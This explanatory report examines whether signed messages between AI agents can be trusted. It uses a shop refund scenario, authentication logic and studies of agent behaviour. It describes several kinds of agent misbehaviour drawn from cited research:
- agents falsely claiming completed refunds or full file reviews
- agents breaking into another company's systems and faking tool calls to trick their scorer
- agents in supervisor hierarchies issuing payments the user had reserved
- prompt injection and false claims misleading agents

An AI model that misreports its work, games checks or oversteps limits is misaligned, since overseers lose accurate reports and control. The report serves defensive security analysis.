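*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to attest a guardrail, which is software that screens what an agent receives or produces. A developer might claim to run one but skip it to save money. In the proposed design, a public program *f* contains the guardrail and runs in a protected area of a computer. The cloud provider's system records a hash *m* of *f*. The developer then loads the private agent, which is never hashed. For each input *x* and response *r*, the system signs *m* together with Hash(*x*, *r*). A user can compute both hashes independently and check the signature.

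The checks detected all the tampering that Jin and colleagues tried, including 10 modified guardrails and 100 modified responses. But Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they used, identified only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways around it. The proof shows that the guardrail ran, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety.

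*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorised job. AEGIS could catch S if a hostile email led S to read payroll records. It would probably be less useful against a false claim that a manager approved a refund, because requesting refunds is part of S's job.

### What attribution is still worth

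Knowing which key signed a message still helps when something goes wrong. If the shop discovers 40 improper refunds, it can search for every request signed with S's key and see when they began. If several agents passed along the claim of approval, their signed messages can show which one introduced it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that it is otherwise difficult to determine which component in such a chain of agents caused an error.

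The logs need protection too. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each log entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the values passed to the tool. It also includes a hash of the previous entry, and the organisation signs the result, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. But the log doesn't yet contain hashes of the prompt or the model's reasoning. An investigator could use it to establish that S requested a refund, but not why. The reason matters because a hijacked agent's entries can look legitimate.

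Signatures can also help settle who pays. Non-repudiation shows that someone used a key, but not what anyone intended. A signed request for a $1,200 refund looks the same whether the marketplace wanted it, a customer tricked the marketplace's agent or the model made a mistake. If companies agree beforehand that each is responsible for whatever its agents sign, the arbitrator doesn't need to work out what the agent or its operator meant. The agencies similarly advise organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in advance.

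Finally, the shop can revoke a key, so that P stops accepting requests signed with it. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and rejecting any key not in it. Kasselman and colleagues favour keys that expire quickly and renew automatically, as an alternative to revocation. If S's key lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. But an attacker who still controls S's process can obtain the next key, because SPIRE's helper will find the same properties as before.

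Revoking S's key works well against a thief who no longer has access to S's machine. If the problem is a false entry in S's memory, revoking the key gives the shop time to investigate, but S will make the same mistake with a new key unless someone removes the entry.

### The questions NIST has asked

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public about many of these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should be fixed or last only for a task. It also asked whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. Other questions covered what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how operators should issue, update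 and revoke its keys, and how to link its actions to a person's authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny.

A fixed identity makes it easier to trace S's actions over several months, but it may cover several models and many versions of the prompt. A separate identity for each task limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but the shop has to issue far more identities and record which ones belonged to S. The shop could combine the two by giving S a permanent name and a short-lived key for each task.

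*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends adding the model, its version and its capabilities to an agent's identity, so that receivers can consider them when granting access. P could then treat S more cautiously after an update. This works only if someone checks the metadata, since an attacker who controls S could otherwise keep reporting the old model.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NIST's project to demonstrate possible solutions was still being planned. The project will begin with agents inside organisations, where the operator can see and control the systems. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

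## Why a genuine message can still be false or harmful

S's key stays valid while its prompt, memory and context change, so P can receive a message that is genuine and still wrong. "Genuine" here means only that the message passes every identity, integrity and freshness check. The argument that such checks cannot settle whether P should act has four steps:

1. P's verification depends only on S's public key, the bytes received, the time, and the record of messages P has already accepted.
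2. S's runtime will also sign messages when an attacker controls S, when hostile text has misled it, or when it has made a mistake.
3. Verification therefore gives the same result for these messages as for honest and accurate ones.
4. So the fact that a message passed does not help P tell them apart.

The first step follows from how P's runtime checks a message. The runtime in effect computes a function *V*(*K*, *m*, *σ*, *t*, *R*) that returns "accept" or "reject", where *K* is S's public key, *m* the message, *σ* the signature, *t* the current time and *R* the record of earlier messages. None of these inputs records what a manager did or what S's model read before it wrote the request.

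The second step depends on how operators build agents. It would be false of an agent whose runtime checked every claim against the shop's records before signing, but most runtimes sign whatever the model writes. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, objects that mutual TLS and HTTP signatures prove who sent a message, but "the sender is the very party whose claims are in doubt".

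Genuine messages may be mostly true, and P may have other ways to spot the false ones. For example, a hijacked S might ask for an unusual amount or send 30 requests in a minute, and P can watch for this by checking the content and pattern of requests. The signature only assures P that the content came from S. Even with these checks, an attacker who knows what a normal request looks like can make S send exactly the bytes that an honest S would have sent.

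### How S comes to sign a bad message

In the worst case, an attacker controls S's runtime and can sign any text with S's key, whether or not the model wrote it. Alternatively, the attacker may control only a sub-agent to which S has delegated work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats this as a separate threat, because the damage depends on how much authority the sub-agent received. If S gave it more authority than its task needed, the attacker gets the extra authority too.

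To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to put an instruction in text that S reads, such as a customer's email. S then becomes a confused deputy, which *Delegation Without Trust* describes as an authorized agent put to a use that was not intended.

Hostile text doesn't need to contain an instruction. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied coding agents that choose between competing software packages. In one example, the package "connreef" had a release 14 months newer than its rival's and 69 times as many weekly downloads. The rival's publisher added a false sentence to its own description, claiming that its package had replaced connreef and that connreef was no longer being developed. The agent installed the rival. Software that screens for instructions would find none in that sentence or in "your manager has already agreed to this".

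S can also send a false report without being attacked. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded customer-service runs in which agents served simulated customers and a program checked the final state of the database. In one example, an airline agent told the customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, which is about one run in ten. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, such claims made up only 3% of failures.

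The models in Advani's study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, but later ones also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. They then compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap, even though it had the correct information in its context. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to a one-line refund request.

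A genuine message can also be false because the facts have changed since the sender checked them. Suppose a manager approves a refund at 9:00 and S reads the approval. The manager withdraws it at 9:05, and S sends its request at 9:10. The nonce is new and the timestamp is correct, but the approval is no longer in effect. As Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, a freshness check covers when someone issued a proof, not whether the state it describes still holds.

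Finally, S may pursue the wrong goal. If its developers rewarded it for closing tickets, it might request refunds only because they end conversations quickly. Smyth and colleagues cite a much more serious case from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation on a security test. The agents coordinated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to trick the program that scored them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, so an investigator who relied on the transcripts alone would have started from false records.

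In all these cases S keeps its access. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents, separates what an agent believes, what it intends and what it is permitted to do. Bad input can change an agent's beliefs and intentions within seconds, but its permissions usually stay as the operator set them when the agent authenticated.

### The missing premises in a 1989 logic

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, developed a small formal logic for working out what each party to an authentication protocol is entitled to believe. It is helpful here because it separates the assumptions that lie between receiving a message and acting on it. "Believes" has a technical meaning in the logic: if P believes *X*, P may act as though *X* is true. Three of its rules matter for the refund request. In the version for public keys, with {*X*}K⁻¹ standing for *X*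 signed with S's private key, they are:

```
Message meaning:
  P believes K is S's public key,  P sees {X}K⁻¹
    ⟹  P believes (S said X)

Nonce verification:
  P believes X is fresh,  P believes (S said X)
    ⟹  P believes (S believes X)

Jurisdiction:
  P believes (S controls X),  P believes (S believes X)
    ⟹  P believes X
```

Let *X* be "a manager has approved this refund". S's certificate links the key to S, and the signature is valid, so P can conclude by the first rule that S said *X* at some time. The request also contains a new nonce, and a message with one fresh part counts as fresh. P can then conclude by the second rule that S believes *X*. No key or nonce can justify that step. Burrows and colleagues explicitly assume that a principal believes whatever it says.

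The third rule also assumes that S "controls" *X*, meaning that S is an authority on *X* and P should trust it on the matter. Cryptography can therefore show P only that S recently said *X*. The shop has to find grounds for the other two assumptions elsewhere.

Both were reasonable for the protocols of the time. A typical *X* was "this key is good for A and B to use", and it came from a server that generated such keys. Burrows and colleagues wrote that they made no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy principal. In the journal version, they also asked designers to ensure that each principal believes the statements it generates. A programmer can do this for a key server by reading its code, but it is much harder for a language model that has just read a stranger's email.

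Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, argued that honesty was not a reasonable assumption and removed it from the logic. Some perfectly good protocols require a principal to forward messages that it doesn't believe. They also argued that honesty is not well defined, since the same protocol may be honest in one environment and dishonest in another. In their version, "S says *X*" means that S has sent *X* recently, and two axioms replace the second and third rules:

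```
X is fresh    and  S said X   ⟹  S says X
S controls X  and  S says X   ⟹  X
```

P no longer needs to know what S believes, but its conclusion now depends entirely on the assumption "S controls *X*". That assumption is safe only if *X* is true whenever S says it. If a shop lets P assume this about managers' approvals, the shop is assuming that no email, false memory or mistake will ever lead S to report an approval that doesn't exist.

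Abadi and Tuttle also added a notation for forwarding. If S marks the customer's words as forwarded, P learns what they were, but S has not asserted them. A principal that marks something as forwarded without having received it is responsible for the content as if it had asserted it. Agents could use the same distinction, but a language model summarising an email can easily lose it, turning "the customer writes that a manager agreed" into "a manager has approved this refund".

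Louck and colleagues propose a concept they call standing, a modern relative of jurisdiction. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no standing to declare that a competitor's package is frozen. A package registry can check standing from its account records without finding out whether the claim is true. Similarly, a manager has standing to approve a large refund, but S does not. Standing is weaker than "controls" in Abadi and Tuttle's sense, because a publisher with standing to describe its own package may still lie about it. A signature doesn't confer standing, and the false claims about competitors succeeded in 69 of 72 cases with a valid signature and in 72 of 72 without one.

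A signature can, however, prove some statements true. If the manager signs "I approve this refund", the refund is approved, because a manager approves a refund by saying so. P would therefore do better to require the manager's signature than to accept S's report of the approval. The refund could still be a mistake, because a customer may have deceived the manager.

The table shows which assumption fails first in each case above under the original 1989 rules. It also includes the theft of S's key for comparison.

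| What has happened | First assumption to fail |
|---|---|
| A thief signs with a copy of S's key | Only S uses S's key |
| An attacker controls S's runtime | S believes what it says |
| An email instructs S to report an approval | S believes what it says |
| A customer falsely mentions an approval, and S accepts it | S is an authority on managers' approvals |
| S reports a refund that its own records show it never made | S believes what it says |
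| A manager withdraws an approval after S has read it | S is an authority on whether the approval still stands |
| S wants to close the ticket and invents an approval | S believes what it says |

Better key storage helps only with the case in the first row. In the fourth and sixth cases, S is sincere, so even a perfect lie detector for language models would not help P.

### What a valid signature does to the odds

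Suppose 100 messages name S as the sender. Outsiders forged 5 of them, S sent 1 while hijacked, and S sent the other 94 honestly. Without signatures, 6% of the messages P accepts are bad. If P requires a valid signature, it rejects the 5 forgeries and accepts 95 messages, of which 1 (about 1.05%) is bad.

This is a large improvement, but all of it comes from removing forgeries. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message with a valid signature came from a hijacked S and not an honest one:

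```
P(hijacked | valid)     1     P(valid | hijacked)     1     1     1
-------------------  = --- × --------------------- = --- × --- = ---
P(honest | valid)      94     P(valid | honest)      94     1    94
```

Both kinds of message always have valid signatures, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 94.

Signatures help less when honest mistakes outnumber forgeries. Suppose S makes false claims as often as the agents did in Advani's airline and retail tasks, and the 100 messages include 5 forgeries, 10 false reports and 85 true ones. Checking signatures removes the 5 forgeries, which lowers the bad share from 15% to 10 in 95, or about 10.5%.

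Attackers may also change their methods. If the attacker behind one of the five forgeries in the first example learns to hijack S instead, P accepts 2 hijacked messages along with the 94 honest ones, and the share of accepted messages that are bad doubles to about 2.1%.

The risk also grows when agents pass work along a chain. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, the chance that at least one is hijacked is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Even in a chain with a hijacked agent, every signature would still verify. Real hijackings are unlikely to be independent, because one hostile document may affect several agents that use the same model. If each agent's risk were still 1%, fewer chains would then contain a hijacked agent, but those that did would tend to contain several.

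A later agent may notice the problem and stop it, or it may build on it. *PCM* warns that a false claim accepted at one step becomes a premise for every agent after it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

Whether a bad share of 1.05% is tolerable depends on what P can do. If every bad request were for $120, the shop would lose an average of about $1.26 per genuine request, which it might accept. But whoever hijacks S can choose the amount, and at $10,000 per bad request, the average loss rises to about $105.

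### Signed caller ID

Telephone companies have already tried something similar on a national scale. Fraudsters have long been able to make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, which is known as spoofing. In 2018 the US industry set up a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that puts a call onto the network signs information about it. The signed data include the company's name, the calling number and a grade:

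- **A** means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B** means that it knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number.
- **C** means that it can vouch for neither, for example because the call came from abroad.

A valid signature on a phone call shows the recipient's phone company which company signed it. The signed call also carries a grade, which is the signing company's claim about its customer and can be false.

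The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. An AI support agent makes the same mistake when it reports that a manager approved a refund because the customer who wants the refund said so.

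Figures that companies and trade groups gave the FCC suggest the problem is widespread. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, says 48% of illegal calls carry an A grade. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. These organisations have a commercial interest in the rules, but the FCC itself concludes that many calls carry improper grades, although it was still seeking comment on its proposals.

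The grades still carry some information. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) uses data from hundreds of phone companies that are customers of TransNexus, which sells software for detecting robocalls (automated calls). Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The cryptography is the same for all three grades, so the difference is probably due to many phone companies checking their customers before giving an A. But the ten companies with the highest proportions of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, so a recipient also needs to know which company gave the grade.

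### Fewer attackers and more accountable operators

Signing is still useful because most potential attackers don't have S's key and so can't forge its signature. The gain is large where agents would otherwise have no such protection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents often recognise each other by role descriptions and conversational context, which anyone able to insert a message can imitate. Once P requires S's signature, an attacker has to steal the key, break into S's systems or influence what S reads.

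The first two are difficult, but the third may only require an email to customer service. Signing therefore stops attackers who can reach P's network but not anyone who can email S, which for a shop includes every customer.

Attackers may also move to the weakest signer. According to TNS, a company that analyses call traffic, the seven largest US carriers originated 8% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2022 and 2% a year later. TNS attributes the drop to progress in call signing. But these are shares of the total, so some callers may have switched to smaller carriers.

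A second reply is that signatures make operators accountable. If the shop must pay for whatever S signs, it has reason to test S, restrict what it reads and keep its software up to date. This should reduce bad messages, as long as someone makes the shop pay.

The telephone system shows how much depends on that condition. The framework's governing body, STI-GA, can revoke the credentials that companies need for signing. It told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked them only from companies that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. Government action had more effect. STI-GA (2026) reports that many authorised companies were removed and added in 2025 because of FCC enforcement and other orders. The FCC now proposes to make STI-GA investigate bad signers more actively.

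The threat of liability can make the shop more careful, but it does not deter a customer who tricks S and never signs anything.

### A good record

P could also trust S because S has been reliable, but without signatures P could not be sure that the earlier messages came from S. Suppose the shop has checked 1,000 of S's past requests, chosen at random, and found no bad ones. If S's error rate *p* stayed constant, the chance of this result was (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.3%, so the shop can be fairly confident that *p* was lower than that.

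Someone must check requests against the database, because a lack of complaints is weaker evidence that the requests were correct. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will not complain, and false claims of success can go unnoticed for a long time.

The record is also weak evidence of how S will behave in new conditions. An attacker can wait until S has earned a higher limit, or try an email unlike any S has seen before. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in a model's weights, which cause no unusual behaviour until a particular trigger appears, so monitoring S's behaviour cannot reveal them beforehand. A record can therefore justify trusting S with routine, low-value requests, but it's a poor guide to how S will respond to someone trying to deceive it.

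There is also no general method for proving beforehand that an agent is safe. Shi and colleagues adapt a classic result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They imagine an agent with instructions to simulate some program and delete all the files on a machine if, and only if, that program stops. A checker that could always determine whether an agent was safe could then also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. This rules out a perfect checker for all possible agents, but engineers can still prove useful facts about a particular system. For example, they can prove that P's payment software never sends more than $100 without a manager's signature, and they don't need to predict anything about S to do so.

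### Signers that check before they sign

The strongest objection is to the second step of the argument. S's runtime doesn't have to sign everything the model writes. The shop could program it to look up each refund in the approvals database and sign the request only if it finds a matching, current approval. A signature from S would then be evidence that the refund was approved, as well as evidence that S sent the request.

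In the numerical example, suppose this check stops 90% of the messages from a hijacked S and none of the honest ones. The middle fraction in Bayes' rule drops from 1 to 0.1, and the bad share of the messages that P accepts falls from about 1.05% to about 0.11%. The same signature is now stronger evidence that a message is honest because the runtime no longer signs most of the bad ones.

This reply succeeds under three conditions. First, ordinary software must do the check, because the email that misleads the model about an approval could also mislead it about whether it had checked. Second, there must be a record to check. A database can show whether a manager approved a refund, but probably not whether the goods arrived broken. Third, P must know what S's runtime checks before signing, because a request signed without those checks looks the same.

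Caller ID again shows the risk of letting signers set their own criteria. The technical standard let each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. In TNS data for the first half of 2025, which the FCC cites, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

Zhu and colleagues assume that honest principals do not sign unsupported false claims. A runtime that checks claims before signing them can let an engineer test that assumption. But an attacker who takes over the runtime can skip the check and sign anyway. The *PCM* design therefore gives agents no signing keys. Separate software holds the keys and records each agent's calls in a log that the agent cannot write to. An attacker who controls S could still send P a false claim, but could not add a record to support it.

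## How agents respond to authenticated false claims

Once P's runtime has accepted a false message from S, P's model and the payment tool determine whether the shop loses money. The runtime may mark the sender's identity as verified in the model's input, which could make the model more likely to act on the message. Zhu and colleagues measured how such information changes what models do in experiments published in October 2026.

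### Delivery, authorisation and execution

Their main example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent passes on a signed message stating that the claim is approved, and another agent can ask a tool to pay it. Zhu and colleagues describe a system like this with three separate structures:

- The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorisation hypergraph lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough for each protected action, such as a payment.
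- The execution graph records who can request each action, and whether the tool checks for a valid proof of approval before carrying it out.

In the refund example, S can send messages to P, but only a manager can approve a refund above $100, and only P can request the payment. If researchers compare two multi-agent systems that differ in who can send messages to whom, who can approve actions and who can request them, they can't tell which difference made one system safer.

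A proof π is a set of signed approvals. The tool accepts it for a particular action if

```
Verify(π) = Bind(π)  and  Fresh(π)
            and  Q ⊆ signers(π) for some approved group Q
```

Bind(π) means that the approvals refer to this action, object and version. Fresh(π) means that the approvals are recent enough, and signers(π) is the set of different people or services that signed. A valid proof, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the claim is true.

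### The same claim in two hidden states

Each task comes in two versions. In one, the official record supports the claim, and in the other it doesn't. The model can't see the record, and everything it does see is the same in both versions. It can request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The researchers compare two rates:

```
F = Pr(model requests the action | the claim is false)
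T = Pr(model requests the action | the claim is true)
```

If F and T rise together, the model is relying more on the claim. If T rises above F, it is getting better at telling true claims from false ones. But a model that sees identical text in both versions cannot tell them apart, so T and F can differ only by chance. The experiments therefore measure how much a model relies on a claim, not how well it would detect a lie that left some trace in the text, such as an unusual amount.

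The tasks are synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues do not estimate how often such failures happen in real deployments. They used four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Not every experiment has usable results for all four.

### Authenticated delegation

One experiment, with 24 tasks and 1,008 model calls, compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated agent that also had delegated authority. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the validity checks. Authenticated delegation raised Claude's rate of acting on false claims by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points, and Nemotron's by 33.3 to 37.5 points. Both models also acted on more true claims, by similar amounts. The difference between the results for true and false claims stayed within 4.2 points in either direction, or one task in 24.

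This extra reliance can be reasonable if most authenticated claims are true. Suppose authentication leads P to act on 40 more of every 100 claims, whether or not they are true. If 99% of authenticated claims are true, the shop issues about 40 more correct refunds and less than one more incorrect refund. If half are false, as in the experiment, it issues 20 more of each. A model that trusts authenticated senders may do well for months, until someone hijacks one of them. The attacker then benefits from that trust, because P is more likely to act on a false claim when S has signed it.

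The design doesn't show which part of the treatment caused the increase, because the model learned both who the sender was and that the sender had authority to approve the action. An employee would probably give more weight to the sender's authority, and a model might too.

### Identity cues without delegation

A later experiment separated the two. In each of its 60 tasks, the model only recommended an action and had no tool to carry it out. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the protected action, first for false claims and then for true ones.

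| What came with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
| Wording that asserted authority | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| A verified sender identity | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Evidence of origin that was out of date or out of scope | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Similar-looking metadata with no bearing on authority | 0 / 0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

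A verified identity did not affect every model in the same way. Claude never chose the action and Llama almost always did, so a verified identity could not lower Claude's rate and could barely raise Llama's. Nemotron stopped acting on both true and false claims when it saw a verified identity, so it became more reluctant to act without becoming more accurate.

The last row makes Nemotron's result hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues included irrelevant metadata as a control, expecting no effect, but it raised Nemotron's rate on false claims from 50.0% to 83.3%. Nemotron may have been reacting to the format of the extra text rather than its meaning. Llama's lower rate in the fourth row suggests that it did take some account of dates or scope.

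The same line in P's context, such as "sender identity verified", could make one model stop paying refunds and leave another paying nearly all of them, so the shop would have to test the line's effect on its own model.

### The authority cut

Zhu and colleagues also ask how many signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. They call this number the authority cut. For an action *x*, it is the size of the smallest group whose joint approval is enough:

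```
κ(x) = min |Q|,  over all groups Q that may authorise x
```

The cut is 1 if any one manager can approve a large refund, and 2 if the shop requires approval from two of its three managers. Adding more agents between the managers and P doesn't change the cut, because those agents only carry the approvals.

The formula assumes that each signer controls its own key independently, that nobody can forge a signature, and that honest signers do not sign unsupported false claims. If the shop keeps two managers' keys in the same account, a thief who breaks into that one account can satisfy a two-of-three rule, even though the formula gives 2. An attacker could also deceive two honest managers with the same forged document, which breaks the third assumption without compromising either key.

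Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on Llama with 80 tasks and 960 model calls. They varied the number of compromised signers under three policies: one signer, two required signers, and any two of three. The tool carried out the protected action on 0% of false claims when fewer signers were compromised than the policy required, and on 100% once the number of compromised signers reached that requirement. Llama also completed every task in which the claim was true.

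These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because only models that passed behavioural controls in a pilot qualified. Zhu and colleagues excluded Claude and Nemotron, which gave correctly formatted answers but failed these controls. They acknowledge that this rule could exclude a model for being cautious. Llama acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims in the experiment on identity cues, so its 0% here doesn't show a general habit of refusing. The result confirms that the mechanism works as designed with one selected model.

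The authority cut measures how hard it is to produce a valid proof, but it doesn't predict whether P will wait for one. In an earlier experiment with Claude and Nemotron, Nemotron requested the protected action on 40% to 50% of false claims even when no signer was compromised and no valid proof of the claim could exist. Claude requested it on none of those claims. With two compromised signers, Claude requested it on 33.3% of false claims when two particular signers were required and on 3.3% when any two of three would do, although the cut is 2 in both cases. Claude also requested it on only 0.8% of true claims under the two-of-three rule, so its low rate on false claims there may simply mean that it hardly ever acted.

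### Requests and completed actions

The payment tool can enforce the rule even when P's model doesn't. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave each of the four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs. A tool gate, an ordinary program that refuses any action without valid authorisation, checked each request.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
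| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because every request must pass through the gate, which rejects every invalid proof. The empirical finding is in the middle column, where the models differ. An operator who looked only at completed payments would think all four models equally safe, and would discover the difference only if the gate failed or someone connected P to a tool without a gate.

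The gate turned down 257 requests. The researchers then showed the model an up-to-date official record, and in all 257 cases it chose a safe step. This is encouraging, but the model had already been given the correct answer, so the result doesn't show that P would stop to check the record without help.

The researchers also tested ten defects in the proofs, such as a wrong scope or a repeated signer. Only one, the replay of an out-of-date proof, greatly reduced requests in at least three models. The rate fell by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can read a date in its context, but detecting a cryptographic fault requires the tool.

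An agent that believes a false claim can waste work even when a reliable gate blocks its actions. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, sent the same falsehood to simulated workers in a mining settlement. Workers set to trust the source made roughly 900 futile attempts per run, while those set to distrust it made none. The settlement's ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. The experiment shows how much work an agent can waste after believing a falsehood, but not how readily a language model would believe one, because these workers followed fixed rules. The equivalent in the shop might be a P that spends all day requesting a refund the payment tool keeps rejecting.

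### Labels on other agents

Work on how agents influence each other began with cruder attacks. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that hostile instructions in a document could spread from the first agent that read it to others that never saw it. Marking messages as written by an agent did not stop this on its own, but it helped when combined with other defences. The paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are long out of date. More recent experiments test whether a label identifying an agent changes how far others follow it.

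Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when a label put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it put them in another group. The groups were AI or human, the same or a different model family, and two arbitrary colours. The labels contained no information about who was right, yet the rate fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the groups were colours.

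Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the group effect, so agents that reason before they act may be less affected. Still, authentication would not have prevented the original effect, because a label can be true but irrelevant to the answer.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing authentication itself. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator agent divides work among four subagents. One has a private instruction to behave in a risky way, such as ignoring danger or carrying out an attack hidden in the task, and the others serve the user. The orchestrator sees a label for each subagent and decides which ones to consult, whose advice to take and which one may change files. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator followed the risky one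 in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and runtime.

Labels affected which subagents the orchestrator consulted. It obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, however, the set of models changes along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

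Mao and colleagues then added a form of attestation for one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. Software checked that each subagent was running the provider's model on record and reported to the orchestrator that the identity was genuine. The risky subagent could pass this check because the risk came from its instructions, not its model. The harm score, on a 0 to 100 scale, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 with one runtime, from 20.6 to 23.4 with another and from 16.7 to 16.9 with a third.

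Mao and colleagues attribute the increases in harm to attestation keeping the identity label and making it more credible. This is plausible and fits the delegation result for Claude and Nemotron, but the harm scores alone don't establish it. Hiding the labels completely also raised harm slightly with two of the three runtimes, although it improved most of the other measures. Attestation made the agents better at recognising risks with two of the three runtimes, and the third increase in harm from attestation is too small to mean much. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that attesting the model didn't protect the user from a misled subagent, and weaker evidence that it increased harm.

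### When agents rewrite what they pass on

Agents rarely forward a message unchanged. They summarise it or turn it into a new instruction, then sign the result with their own key. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this rewriting matters. When the final message was held fixed, changing its route made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons across the four models. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, one route led to fewer payments on false claims than another, by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude. The same route led to 6.7 points more for Llama and made no difference for Nemotron. At least 97.5% of the valid proofs survived even on the better-performing of GPT-5.4's two routes. Changes to the content affected the outcome while the signatures remained valid, and no route was safest for every model.

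Rewriting can lose a restriction even when nobody is attacking. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but were not allowed to issue any payment until the user approved. They had the tools to issue payments throughout.

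A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and a network of equal peers in 0.7%. When supervisors divided the work and passed it down to workers, the rate was 11.7%. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and made more tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the top supervisor restated the task. Hierarchies completed more of the required work, 97.1% against about 86% for the other arrangements, which gives companies a reason to use them.

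Xu and colleagues did not test signatures, but signing each handoff would probably not have helped, because the restriction was already missing from the supervisor's genuine instructions. A worker that fully trusts its authenticated supervisor would have no reason to hesitate before following them.

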